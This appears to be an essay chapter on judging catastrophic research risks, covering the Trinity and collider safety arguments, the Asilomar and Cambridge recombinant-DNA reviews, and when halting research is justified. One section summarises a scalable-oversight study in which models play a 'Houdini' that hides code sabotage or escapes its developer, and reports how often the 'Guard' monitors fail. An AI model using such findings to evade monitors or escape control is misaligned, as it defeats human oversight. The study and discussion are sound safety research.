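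In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) infers that Compton probably did give the figure Buck attributed to him. Kent reasons that a man accused of gambling with humanity would surely have corrected her, and Compton apparently never did. But Kent can't see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure. LA-602 contains no probability of disaster and nothing from which to derive one. When Kent made enquiries in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up.

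The three in a million was probably at most the amount of risk Compton would tolerate. If he did have that limit, he had not seen the calculations he needed to compare it with. Otherwise, there is no record of anyone on the project setting a limit. The number also varies between retellings, and Horgan gives it as one in three million.

### What the colliders might have done

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. After news reports that it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director asked Wit Busza and three other physicists to examine the danger.

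They considered three disasters. One was the black hole. Another was that empty space might be unstable, so that a violent enough collision would tip it into a different state and destroy everything in it. The third, which took up most of their report, involved strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks, unlike ordinary nuclei.

Kent lists what would have to be true for a strangelet to destroy the Earth. Strange matter would have to be stable, and some small pieces of it would have to carry a negative charge. RHIC would have to be able to make such a piece, which would then have to survive being slowed down by the surrounding matter. Finally, it would have to fuse with ordinary nuclei, which its negative charge would attract, and keep growing until it consumed the planet. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to reject the first three conditions, but if those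 were true, the last two would be plausible.

Busza and his colleagues also cited the Moon's survival as evidence. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space that include heavy nuclei, have been striking the Moon for 4.5 billion years. If collisions like RHIC's made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

The weak point of this argument is that the two kinds of collision leave their products moving at different speeds. A cosmic ray hits a nucleus that is standing still, so whatever the collision creates flies onward very fast and might break up before it can do any damage. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and can leave a strangelet almost at rest. The Moon's survival is therefore reassuring only with further assumptions about how strangelets form and whether fast ones survive. Busza's group calculated upper limits on the chance of catastrophe over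 RHIC's planned ten years, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100 billion depending on those assumptions.

In a paper from CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, Arnon Dar and two colleagues tried to avoid the problem of speed. Cosmic rays sometimes hit each other in space, which can leave slow strangelets that later drift into stars. If these strangelets were dangerous, stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. Dar and his colleagues used the rate of exploding stars to put the chance of RHIC quickly destroying the Earth at no more than 2 in 100 million.

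By 2008, when CERN was about to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), people worried mostly about black holes. In 1999, physicists had argued that no collider could come near the energy needed to make one. Some theorists later proposed that space might have extra dimensions, in which case the LHC could make microscopic black holes. CERN's 2003 safety report said that these would evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation. But nobody had observed a black hole doing this, and critics asked what would happen if the theory was wrong.

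In a 2008 paper, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano examined whether black holes made by the LHC could destroy the Earth. If the LHC can make black holes, cosmic rays make them too, but those without an electric charge could shoot straight through the Earth, whereas a slow one from the LHC might stay inside it. The Earth's survival is therefore weak evidence that the LHC is safe. Giddings and Mangano looked at stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole: white dwarfs, which are burnt-out stars with roughly the mass of the Sun in the volume of the Earth, and neutron stars, which are denser still. They calculated that any black hole that could consume the Earth before the Sun dies would consume a white dwarf much sooner, yet astronomers can see white dwarfs that are over a billion years old.

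The argument has to use white dwarfs with weak magnetic fields, because cosmic rays lose energy in a strong field before they hit the star. It also depends on what cosmic rays are made of and how a tiny black hole absorbs matter. But it works even if black holes don't evaporate, which makes it much better than the 2003 answer. CERN's 2008 safety report relied on it.

### How small a risk is small enough

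Dar's group described its limit on the risk, 2 in 100 million, as safe. Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population, then about six billion, and found that it allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The weakest limit from Busza's group, 1 in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would let RHIC run if its radiation were certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public.

He then calculated that the chance of global catastrophe should be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵ (a million billion) a year to be consistent with the risk regulators accept from radiation, even if the lives of future generations count for nothing. Spread over ten years, Dar's limit comes to 2 in a billion a year, two million times higher.

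Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar's group had written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their evidence only limited the risk to 2 in 100 million for each ten-year run. Over 50 million such runs, those limits add up to 1, so the evidence didn't rule out a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth during that time. In the first version of their paper, Busza's group had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

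Busza's group responded to the criticism with a second version, in which they gave tighter limits, dropped the reassuring descriptions, and said they weren't trying to decide what level of risk was acceptable. This correction was possible because the work was public. But Kent understood that the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and as far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for a new decision. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected paper.

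The physicists had a good reply to anyone who multiplied their risk figures by the world's population, because those figures were upper limits, not estimates. If the Moon's survival shows that the risk is below 1 in 100,000, the true risk may still be zero, as Kent himself points out. Nobody expected the 60,000 deaths that the multiplication gives, which are only the most that one piece of evidence leaves open.

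Busza's group also held that the theoretical arguments against strangelets were enough without evidence from the Moon. Kent accepts that this position may be defensible but points out that the public originally heard a different argument.

If the assurance depends on theory, the public needs to know how likely the theory is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. The theory might be false, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made a slip in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then:

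P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

The total chance of disaster is the sum of two parts. The first is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is sound, multiplied by the chance that it is sound. The second is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is flawed. An expert's calculation gives only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound.

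Suppose physicists calculate that an experiment has a 1 in a billion chance of destroying the world. Suppose also that one such argument in 1,000 contains a serious flaw, and that if this one does, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The possibility that the argument is sound then contributes about 1 in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million. The total is about 1,000 times what the physicists reported, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

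A smaller calculated risk wouldn't noticeably lower the total risk in the example. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. With that figure in place of 1 in a billion, the total is still 1 in a million. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008, so that would mean 6,700 expected deaths.

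The formula's weakness is that somebody has to supply the other numbers. The 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster after a mistake is invented, and a physicist could fairly object that it is much too high. Most mistakes in a safety argument don't make the experiment dangerous. Even if the white-dwarf argument turned out to be flawed, black holes would probably still evaporate, and the LHC probably couldn't make them anyway. If that chance were 1 in a trillion instead, the second part of the formula would shrink to 1 in 10¹⁵.

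A second argument for safety therefore helps more than a lower risk estimate from the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if the same people build both arguments on the same theories, both can be wrong for the same reason, so it also helps to assign someone to attack them. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* recommends such a devil's advocate, on the grounds that even a 1 in a million chance of error is alarmingly high when the whole planet is at stake.

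Bethe would have rejected the exercise, since he held that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities". That was reasonable in 1976, after decades of bomb tests and measurements of how nitrogen behaves. It is less convincing for July 1945, when, by Teller's account, the physicists were extrapolating further. Both colliders later ran for years without harm, but this doesn't settle much either, because a risk of 1 in a million would almost certainly have caused no disaster, and if it had caused one, nobody would be here to record it.

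### Suing to stop the collider

In March 2008, two opponents of the LHC, Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho, sued in a federal court in Hawaii to halt work on the machine until the US government had assessed its dangers under environmental law. The judge dismissed the case that September because the United States had paid for only a small part of the LHC and did not control it. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010, ruling that Wagner had no standing to sue over a speculative fear of future harm. It added that, because CERN ran the collider, an American agency's failure to write an environmental report would not be the cause of the Earth's destruction.

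Germany is a member of CERN, and a German citizen asked the country's courts to make the government oppose the experiments. The Federal Constitutional Court turned her down in February 2010. It held that she had to explain coherently how the harm could come about, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. The size of the feared disaster did not excuse her from this, since otherwise anyone could stop any research by imagining a terrible enough result.

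The German court's worry is fair, but few of the people at risk know enough physics to meet its standard. The American rule is worse for this kind of danger because people can't sue until they have been injured, and no one could sue after the world was destroyed.

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, thinks judges can weigh such a case without learning particle physics. In a 2009 article on the LHC, he proposed that they examine the people and institutions behind the assurance. A judge can ask whether the underlying theory is settled, how likely the scientists are to have made an error, whether the organisation looked for danger with an open mind, and who employs the experts. These questions resemble Goldman's tests for a novice choosing between experts. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* explains that a judge shouldn't simply accept a tiny probability, because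 the number is much more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

The LHC does poorly on some of Johnson's questions. The physicists' reason for dismissing black holes changed between 1999, 2003 and 2008, so the theory was less settled than the earlier assurances suggested. Most of the people who wrote CERN's 2008 safety report, including Mangano, worked at CERN. A court could reasonably have ordered an outside review for these reasons, if it thought the review was worth the delay. But the questions can't show how likely a disaster is, since experts with a conflict of interest can still be right, as CERN's apparently were.

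### The same standards applied to AI

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) says he thinks people who talk about AI in public often forget an elementary rule of safety: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He mainly criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, whose editors urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and dismissed such talk as fearmongering. Price argues, without claiming that a doomsday will happen, that the editors would have needed to be almost certain that it won't, and that they had no basis for such certainty when some of the field's leading scientists were worried.

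He suggests commercial aviation as a comparison. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, so the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species. In a population of eight billion, that risk still amounts to 800 expected deaths. Kent's standard for colliders is far stricter.

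AI researchers give much higher numbers. AI Impacts cites a survey in which the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% to 10%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has written that he might accept a risk as high as 2% if humanity got the answers to its greatest questions in return. A 2% risk means 160 million expected deaths, and is over 6,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. The comparison is a little unfair, since the collider figures were ceilings that physicists derived from evidence, while the AI figures are opinions. Still, Busza's group had to rewrite its paper because of a ceiling of 1 in 10,000.

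Price is persuasive about when to take a risk seriously, but that doesn't settle when to stop the research. If a low threshold were enough to stop it, the German court's worry would apply to AI too. Price's safeguard is to listen to people with real expertise, which rules out many imaginary disasters but doesn't resolve disagreements between experts.

It would help if somebody could calculate the risk. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, a group that includes the physicist Max Tegmark, take a first step. They give the name "Compton constant" to the probability that a superintelligent AI would escape human control. (They put Compton's own figure at 3 in 100,000, ten times what Buck reported.)

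Their method assumes that people would control such an AI in stages, with a trusted weak AI supervising a somewhat stronger one, which would then supervise one stronger still. To estimate how often a stage would fail, they had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini". In one, the Guard looks for sabotage hidden in a computer program, and in another it judges a debate. The third is the party game Mafia, where villagers try to find the killer among them. In the fourth, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, and another model decides whether it succeeds.

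They scored the players with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If Houdini's rating is d points higher, the Guard wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), so a Guard 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven. They then measured how much each side's rating in a game rises with a model's general ability, and calculated how many stages would give the best chance of success. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose the gap in general ability is 500 points, the game gives the Guard a 200-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, and both sides' ratings rise point for point with their general ability. With one stage, the Guard is 300 points behind and has a 15% chance of winning. With two stages, it is 50 points behind in each, which gives it a 43% chance per stage and 18% overall. With three stages, the overall chance falls to 16%.

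They estimated that, with a 400-point gap in general ability and the best number of stages, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the sabotage game and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate result is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. They also point out that the danger recurs with each round of oversight. If each round carried a 1% chance of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control would fall to half after 69 rounds.

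None of these figures is the Compton constant, which Engels and colleagues leave for future work to estimate with more realistic tests. Their models deceived only because the researchers told them to, and the calculation assumes that failures at different stages are unrelated. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise lists measuring the reliability of this kind of oversight as a task for researchers.

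LA-602 was convincing because physicists understood the forces between nuclei and could assume the worst wherever they lacked measurements. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI far more capable than people would behave. Suppose a developer announced a Compton constant, the probability of losing control of its AI, of 1 in a million. Suppose also that its method had a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, and that the chance of losing control would then be 1 in 10. By Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula, the overall risk would be about 1 in 100. For outsiders to believe the 1 in a million figure, the developer would have to show them why its method can be trusted, which is much harder than publishing the result.

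## The recombinant DNA moratorium and the citizens' review in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Geneticists in the early 1970s had no good way to estimate the danger of their new experiments. In July 1974 they asked each other to stop some of them, and seven months later they agreed on rules for starting again. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then halted some of the work again while a group of residents considered whether the rules were good enough.

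### The letter and the meeting at Asilomar

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher uses enzymes to cut a piece out of one organism's DNA, joins it to a carrier, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small loop of DNA found in bacteria), and puts the result into a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplies, it copies the foreign piece along with its own DNA. The usual host was *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut, so people worried about what an altered strain might do there.

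In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*. Another scientist objected that the altered bacteria might escape, survive and cause a new disease. The laboratory dropped the experiment, according to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in the magazine of the left-wing group Science for the People.

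Three years later, Berg and ten other leading researchers signed a letter asking scientists to put off the riskiest experiments until the field could meet to discuss them (Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). About 150 people came to that meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, but there were also journalists, a few lawyers and officials, and scientists from companies such as Merck and General Electric. The historian Matthew Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that few women attended and that nobody came from China or the global South. Science for the People's local chapter had no representative there either, but it sent an open letter saying that the public had to take part in such decisions.

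The meeting dealt almost entirely with laboratory safety. It left out human genetic engineering and biological weapons, which a recent treaty had supposedly settled. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), said it focused "on the means, not the ends". The participants also did not discuss who would make money from the technique. Two of these omissions looked worse later. Cobb writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation were involved in a secret biological weapons programme. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had sought a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if the patent application had become public, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

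The participants disagreed about whether they needed rules. James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, heckled that they couldn't measure the risks, and he thought everyone should get on with their experiments. Berg later observed, according to Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, that scientists readily saw the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. A reporter who covered the meeting recalls in the Los Angeles Times' *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (2023) that the participants expected Congress to write much harsher rules if they failed to write their own, and this fear helped bring them together. They voted for a set of guidelines on the last day, with hours to spare.

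The guidelines tied the strength of the containment to the estimated risk of the experiment. A working copy of the Asilomar Conference's summary statement describes four levels:

| Estimated risk | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes | Lab coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals | No sucking liquid into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
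| Moderate | Copying DNA from warm-blooded animals or animal viruses | Gloves, filters on drains, low air pressure to stop air flowing out; hosts that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making an organism that could do severe harm if it escaped | Airlocks, showers, treatment of all waste; rigorously tested hosts |

The statement ranked DNA from warm-blooded animals as riskier than DNA from cold-blooded ones because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. It also asked scientists not to do some experiments for the time being, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

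The best idea in the statement was biological containment, the use of bacteria that can't survive outside the laboratory. Filters and airlocks fail when somebody makes a mistake, but such bacteria are much less dangerous even if they get out. The participants wanted researchers to test these strains before relying on them. They also wanted strict standards at first, which scientists would adjust as they learned more.

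The statement required that, before an experiment began, its leader tell the laboratory's staff about the hazards and let them discuss the matter freely. But it required nothing similar for people who lived nearby.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, turned these ideas into official guidelines. The guidelines ranked physical containment from P1, the least strict, to P4. Most members of the panel that drafted them were scientists who used recombinant DNA or planned to, as Park and Thacher complain, but some still found the guidelines too strict. Charles Thomas, a Harvard biochemist on the panel, told The Harvard Crimson that the draft was "excessively cautious" and the dangers "purely hypothetical". The guidelines applied only to scientists with federal support, so a private company could ignore them.

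### Harvard's plans reach the city council

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-strictest containment level, in the middle of Cambridge. In February 1976 it announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper, and few people came. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of how the Boston area regulated recombinant DNA research, reports that the notice described renovating space for research on "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids". It didn't mention recombinant DNA, so even a careful reader would not have known what there was to object to.

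Several of Harvard's own biologists did object. They invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to hear the university's internal debate. In June a local weekly put the story on its cover, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, read it. He had picked fights with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. But he also represented people who lived beside factories and had seldom had a say in where those factories were built. The group Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a day-care centre.

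Vellucci held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976, before overflowing crowds. In MIT's recording *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), he told Harvard's delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning their abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. He asked why the work couldn't take place in a P4 laboratory far from any town. When he asked the dean of Harvard's public health school how he would feel if this were happening in his own suburb, the dean admitted he would sympathise with the mayor.

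The council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" halt. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the halt covered only experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, but Scheffler describes it as covering all recombinant DNA work. The council extended the halt by three months and then by another 30 days. It also set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on whether the research could harm the city's health.

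### The review board

The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members, and his reasons are in the letter announcing them (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would spend their time trying to sway the neutrals. He rejected a panel of scientists because scientists were the ones who disagreed, and he doubted he could find any who knew the subject well and hadn't already taken a view.

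He named eight residents, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former councillor, and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The city's health commissioner was to chair the board but gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, and Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, took over as chairman. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University academic with ties to Science for the People, also served. Cambridge Day says that none of the members had experience in biological research.

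The board could hire consultants and ask for the laboratory's designs and reports from the universities' safety committees. Over about four months it heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, famous supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and critics. Cambridge Day compares the board to a jury hearing both sides, and Scheffler writes that it expected proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". The members can't have applied that standard literally, because they approved research whose risks nobody had measured, but they put the burden of proof on the scientists who wanted to do the work.

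Their report, which reached the council in January 1977, recommended unanimously that the research go ahead under stricter rules than the NIH's. The council adopted the recommendations on 7 February in Cambridge City Council's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), which made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone in the city, including companies. Laboratories also had to:

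- write a safety manual, train all staff, and submit the manual to a new city committee, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee;
- put technicians and at least one unaffiliated community member on their own safety committees;
- use certified, weakened bacteria in every P3 experiment;
- test the organisms they made for resistance to common antibiotics;
- check, as far as they could, whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' bodies, and report unusual illnesses to the city.

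The ordinance banned experiments that needed more containment than this. If the NIH later relaxed its requirements for an experiment, scientists in Cambridge still needed the city committee's approval. Violations carried a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the laboratory. Vellucci failed to win a ban. He then voted for the ordinance, which passed 9–0, but filed an affidavit recording his opposition, according to The Harvard Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

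### Could laypeople judge the work?

The Cambridge residents neither panicked nor gave the scientists whatever they asked for, and their conclusions were close to those of the experts at Asilomar. This is good evidence against the predictions of trouble made by opponents of citizen review. One of them, a member of the NIH's advisory committee quoted by Park and Thacher, worried about "brush fires" if communities took part in deciding what was hazardous.

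Cambridge Day says that the supporters of the research had the more polished argument, which is weak evidence that they were right. Krimsky's account, printed alongside Park and Thacher's article, suggests that the board did more than defer to experts or favor the better presentation. Its members noticed that many assurances of safety rested on analogies, evolutionary theory and a small amount of data, and some doubted that results from tests under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory. They also saw that the NIH had concentrated on short-term dangers, so they recommended a national register of laboratory workers to help researchers find diseases that took years to appear. Krimsky sat on the board he was praising, but the ordinance does contain the kind of monitoring one would expect from people with these doubts.

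Residents can also know things that visiting experts don't. In 1980 the biotechnology company Biogen applied to open a laboratory in Cambridge, and the city recalled the review board to examine the plan. Scheffler reports that the board's questions revealed wooden sewers, over 100 years old, that were known to leak into basements near the site. Nobody could say whether the laboratory would connect to them. Biogen agreed to sterilise its waste before it left the building. Two years later, a Biogen technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink.

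The board had advantages that another citizens' panel might lack. Two of its members were doctors, it had months to work, and scientists on both sides were willing to testify. Because those scientists disagreed in front of them, the members could use several of Goldman's tests, such as checking who answered objections and who stood to gain. Park and Thacher add that Sullivan happened to choose well, and that a different official might have picked people who would agree with Harvard.

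The board's question was also fairly narrow. In its report, the board said that the philosophical issues raised by genetic research were outside its remit, but insisted that decisions about risk shouldn't be left to "the inner circles of the scientific establishment". The Cambridge review is therefore evidence only that laypeople can judge whether safety claims are well supported and what precautions to require. The board didn't estimate the probability of an epidemic, but the scientists hadn't been able to either.

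Having to give reasons probably improved the board's work, but Massachusetts law didn't require the city to give any. In a later case about toxic chemicals, the state's highest court ruled that local health authorities could restrict research without stating their reasons, so a city could demand pages of evidence from a laboratory and then close it without explaining why.

### Was the scientists' own halt enough?

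The case for Asilomar is strong. The scientists spoke up before anyone had been hurt, gave up work that could have made their careers, and produced rules detailed enough for a government to adopt. Berg judged the official guidelines "remarkably effective", and laboratories around the world still use biosafety levels that developed from the meeting.

A voluntary halt was also easier to keep in 1974 than it would be now. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that so few people were doing such work that they could more or less keep it under control. He thinks a meeting like Asilomar would be hard to repeat because the tools have become cheap and widespread. He also no longer believes only researchers should have a say.

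Even in 1975 the scientists' rules had gaps. The scientists needed the NIH to make the rules binding, and the NIH's guidelines didn't cover industry. The rules also gave residents no part in decisions about a laboratory in their city. Cambridge filled these gaps within its borders, but only after some of Harvard's biologists publicized the planned laboratory.

Critics of Asilomar say the scientists chose the question to keep control of the answer. They asked how to contain an organism, which molecular biologists are well placed to answer, rather than whether to make it or who should profit from it. Krimsky called the Cambridge report a statement against elitism and self-regulation. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and democracy at Harvard, and others object that the Asilomar approach leaves the public and its regulators always trying to catch up. Hurlbut, who has written with Jasanoff,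 argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that the meeting's real legacy is this approach to self-government rather than any particular rule, and that it protects scientists' autonomy in the short run but eventually breeds distrust.

Berg wrote, in a passage that *Trust in Science* quotes, that the scientists feared public debate would bring "crippling restrictions". That doesn't make their concern about safety insincere, since they could have wanted both to keep laboratories safe and to avoid restrictions from Congress. A narrow agenda was also practical, because 150 people could settle it in less than a week. But the objection seems right that the participants, who could say how to do an experiment more safely, had no authority to accept its remaining risk on behalf of people in Cambridge.

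### What the delay cost

Some scientists thought both halts had needlessly delayed safe work. After Cambridge passed the ordinance, David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize-winning virologist at MIT, complained to the university that the city was forbidding research the NIH allowed. "We need to be cloning now," he wrote. Harvard's biologists had to borrow space at MIT or in other states until the university finished its laboratory. Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist who helped found Biogen, took some important experiments to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory, because he feared Cambridge's rules would delay him. A local halt can therefore move research elsewhere without stopping it, and people near the new site may have had no say.

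The feared epidemics have not happened. Experts came to agree that ordinary recombinant DNA work was safe, and the federal government relaxed its rules. Engineered microbes now make insulin and many other drugs. This track record covers a great many experiments over half a century, so it is better than ten quiet years at a single laboratory would be. It suggests that Watson and Thomas were closer to the truth about most of the work than the people who feared new plagues.

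The halts were still reasonable, because nobody could estimate the risk in 1974 and a few months' delay gave time to learn more about it. Researchers later gathered much of this evidence while using weakened bacteria and putting off the most dangerous experiments. The scientists' halt and the one in Cambridge each lasted seven months, and if the contemporary account is right, the Cambridge halt covered only P3 and P4 work. The case for keeping strict rules became weaker as reassuring evidence came in, and the Asilomar statement had said from the beginning that standards should change with the evidence.

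The rules did less damage to the local economy than one might expect. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) even credits them with making Cambridge a centre of biotechnology. Scheffler gives some support for this. Biogen's internal papers from 1980 call Cambridge preferable because "the battle […] has been fought", while nearby towns were unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, faced angry residents in Somerville and Boston, which had no such rules, before it settled in Cambridge. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had passed their own rules.

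But Biogen's scientists also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT, and the universities would have attracted companies anyway. In 1982 the New York Times attributed the industry's faster early growth in California to looser regulation. The safest conclusion is that clear rules didn't drive the industry away and that companies valued their predictability.

### Asilomar as a model, fifty years later

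In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the 50th anniversary of the 1975 meeting. The organisers tried to correct the first meeting's omissions by inviting social scientists, activists, Indigenous representatives and many young researchers. They also put biological weapons, AI and mirror bacteria on the agenda. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told attendees that people remember the 1975 meeting in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of science, or as a self-serving attempt to escape regulation.

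The meeting didn't choose between these views or issue a joint statement. Over the following months, participants produced 27 "entreaties", each needing support from only 10% of them. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the results. In 1975 the scientists made a promise, which the NIH could turn into a rule. People who sign an entreaty ask others to act without committing themselves to anything, which gives a regulator much less to work with. The broader meeting was probably fairer but less able to decide anything. A group of critics still disputed its democratic legitimacy, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025).

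The entreaty on AI in biology borrows the idea of matching precautions to risk. It proposes "data access levels" modelled on biosafety levels, with tighter control over riskier AI models, but says that these would not be enough alone, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. The participants had a recent example in Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of the training data, but within a month of its publication a user had added the missing data and posted the altered model online. Anyone with the skill and a copy of an AI model can undo this kind of safeguard, whereas a weakened bacterium stays weak when another laboratory borrows it.

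People have been trying to repeat the 1975 Asilomar conference for AI since at least 2017, when researchers met at Asilomar and agreed on 23 principles. Quartz points out that AI researchers, unlike the geneticists, still had not agreed on which kinds of research were hazardous and how to limit them. In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In October 2026 the radio report *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (Fountain, 2026) again presented the 1975 conference as a way out of a race in which nobody wants to slow down alone.

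Commercial competition makes the comparison with AI difficult. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. In 1975 the patent was still a secret and the biotechnology industry had barely begun. Cobb concludes that people should debate a technology before large financial interests depend on it, and thinks it is too late to do this for AI. Influenza researchers did agree to a halt in 2012, and biologists have since called for one on mirror bacteria, but both fields had far less money than AI has now.

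Observer prefers Cambridge's approach, with citizens' assemblies on AI in town halls and libraries. The review board is a good precedent for questioning experts, if critics of the companies have enough access to give useful testimony. But Harvard cooperated with the board while the city council was keeping Harvard's most dangerous experiments on hold. An AI company could decline to answer questions from an assembly that lacked the power to pause its work.

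## When stopping research can be justified

The main harm from the halt in Cambridge was a few months' delay for some biologists. A longer halt, or one on research that could cure diseases, might lead to deaths. Anyone who wants to impose such a halt has to explain why they can't wait for evidence of harm, and why the danger outweighs what people would lose.

### Why not wait for the first accident

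People usually make dangerous technology safer by trial and error. When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause and manufacturers fix it. This works because a crash kills a limited number of people and everyone else can learn from it. Virologists could learn a lot from a pandemic caused by an engineered virus, but they couldn't undo its spread. If a technology caused human extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake.

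Courts can't remedy such harm afterwards either. The prospect of paying damages makes builders careful only up to the value of what they own. A laboratory worth $100 million would lose at most $100 million, whether it killed a thousand people or ten million. After an extinction, nobody would be left to pay damages or receive them.

Builders also tend to gain much more than the people they endanger. Suppose a new technology has a 2% chance of killing everyone. If it works, the company's owners become billionaires, and outsiders get cheaper goods and better medicine. The owners might accept the 2% because they stand to gain a fortune, while everyone else bears the same risk for much less. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational even for humanity as a whole, but that builders who care only about their own survival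 should accept a higher risk.

The philosopher David Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, rejects the defence that scientists only discover things and that engineers and politicians decide how to use them. His main example is smallpox. Natural infections ended in 1977, but the United States and the Soviet Union kept frozen samples, partly because some scientists wanted to study them, and the Soviet Union went on to make weapons from the virus. In 1999 the governments again considered destroying the samples, and scientists again objected. One argument for further research is that terrorists might get hold of smallpox, which Koepsell finds circular, since the threat exists only because people preserved the virus.

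Koepsell also attacks what he calls the "eventual" fallacy, the argument that somebody will make the discovery sooner or later, so well-meaning scientists may as well make it first. That argument would justify any research. He proposes that scientists go ahead only if L + P > R, where R is the risk, L is the likelihood that others will discover and use the same thing, and P is the benefit of investigating it now. For smallpox research he puts R at 90, L at 70 and P at 10, so scientists should refrain.

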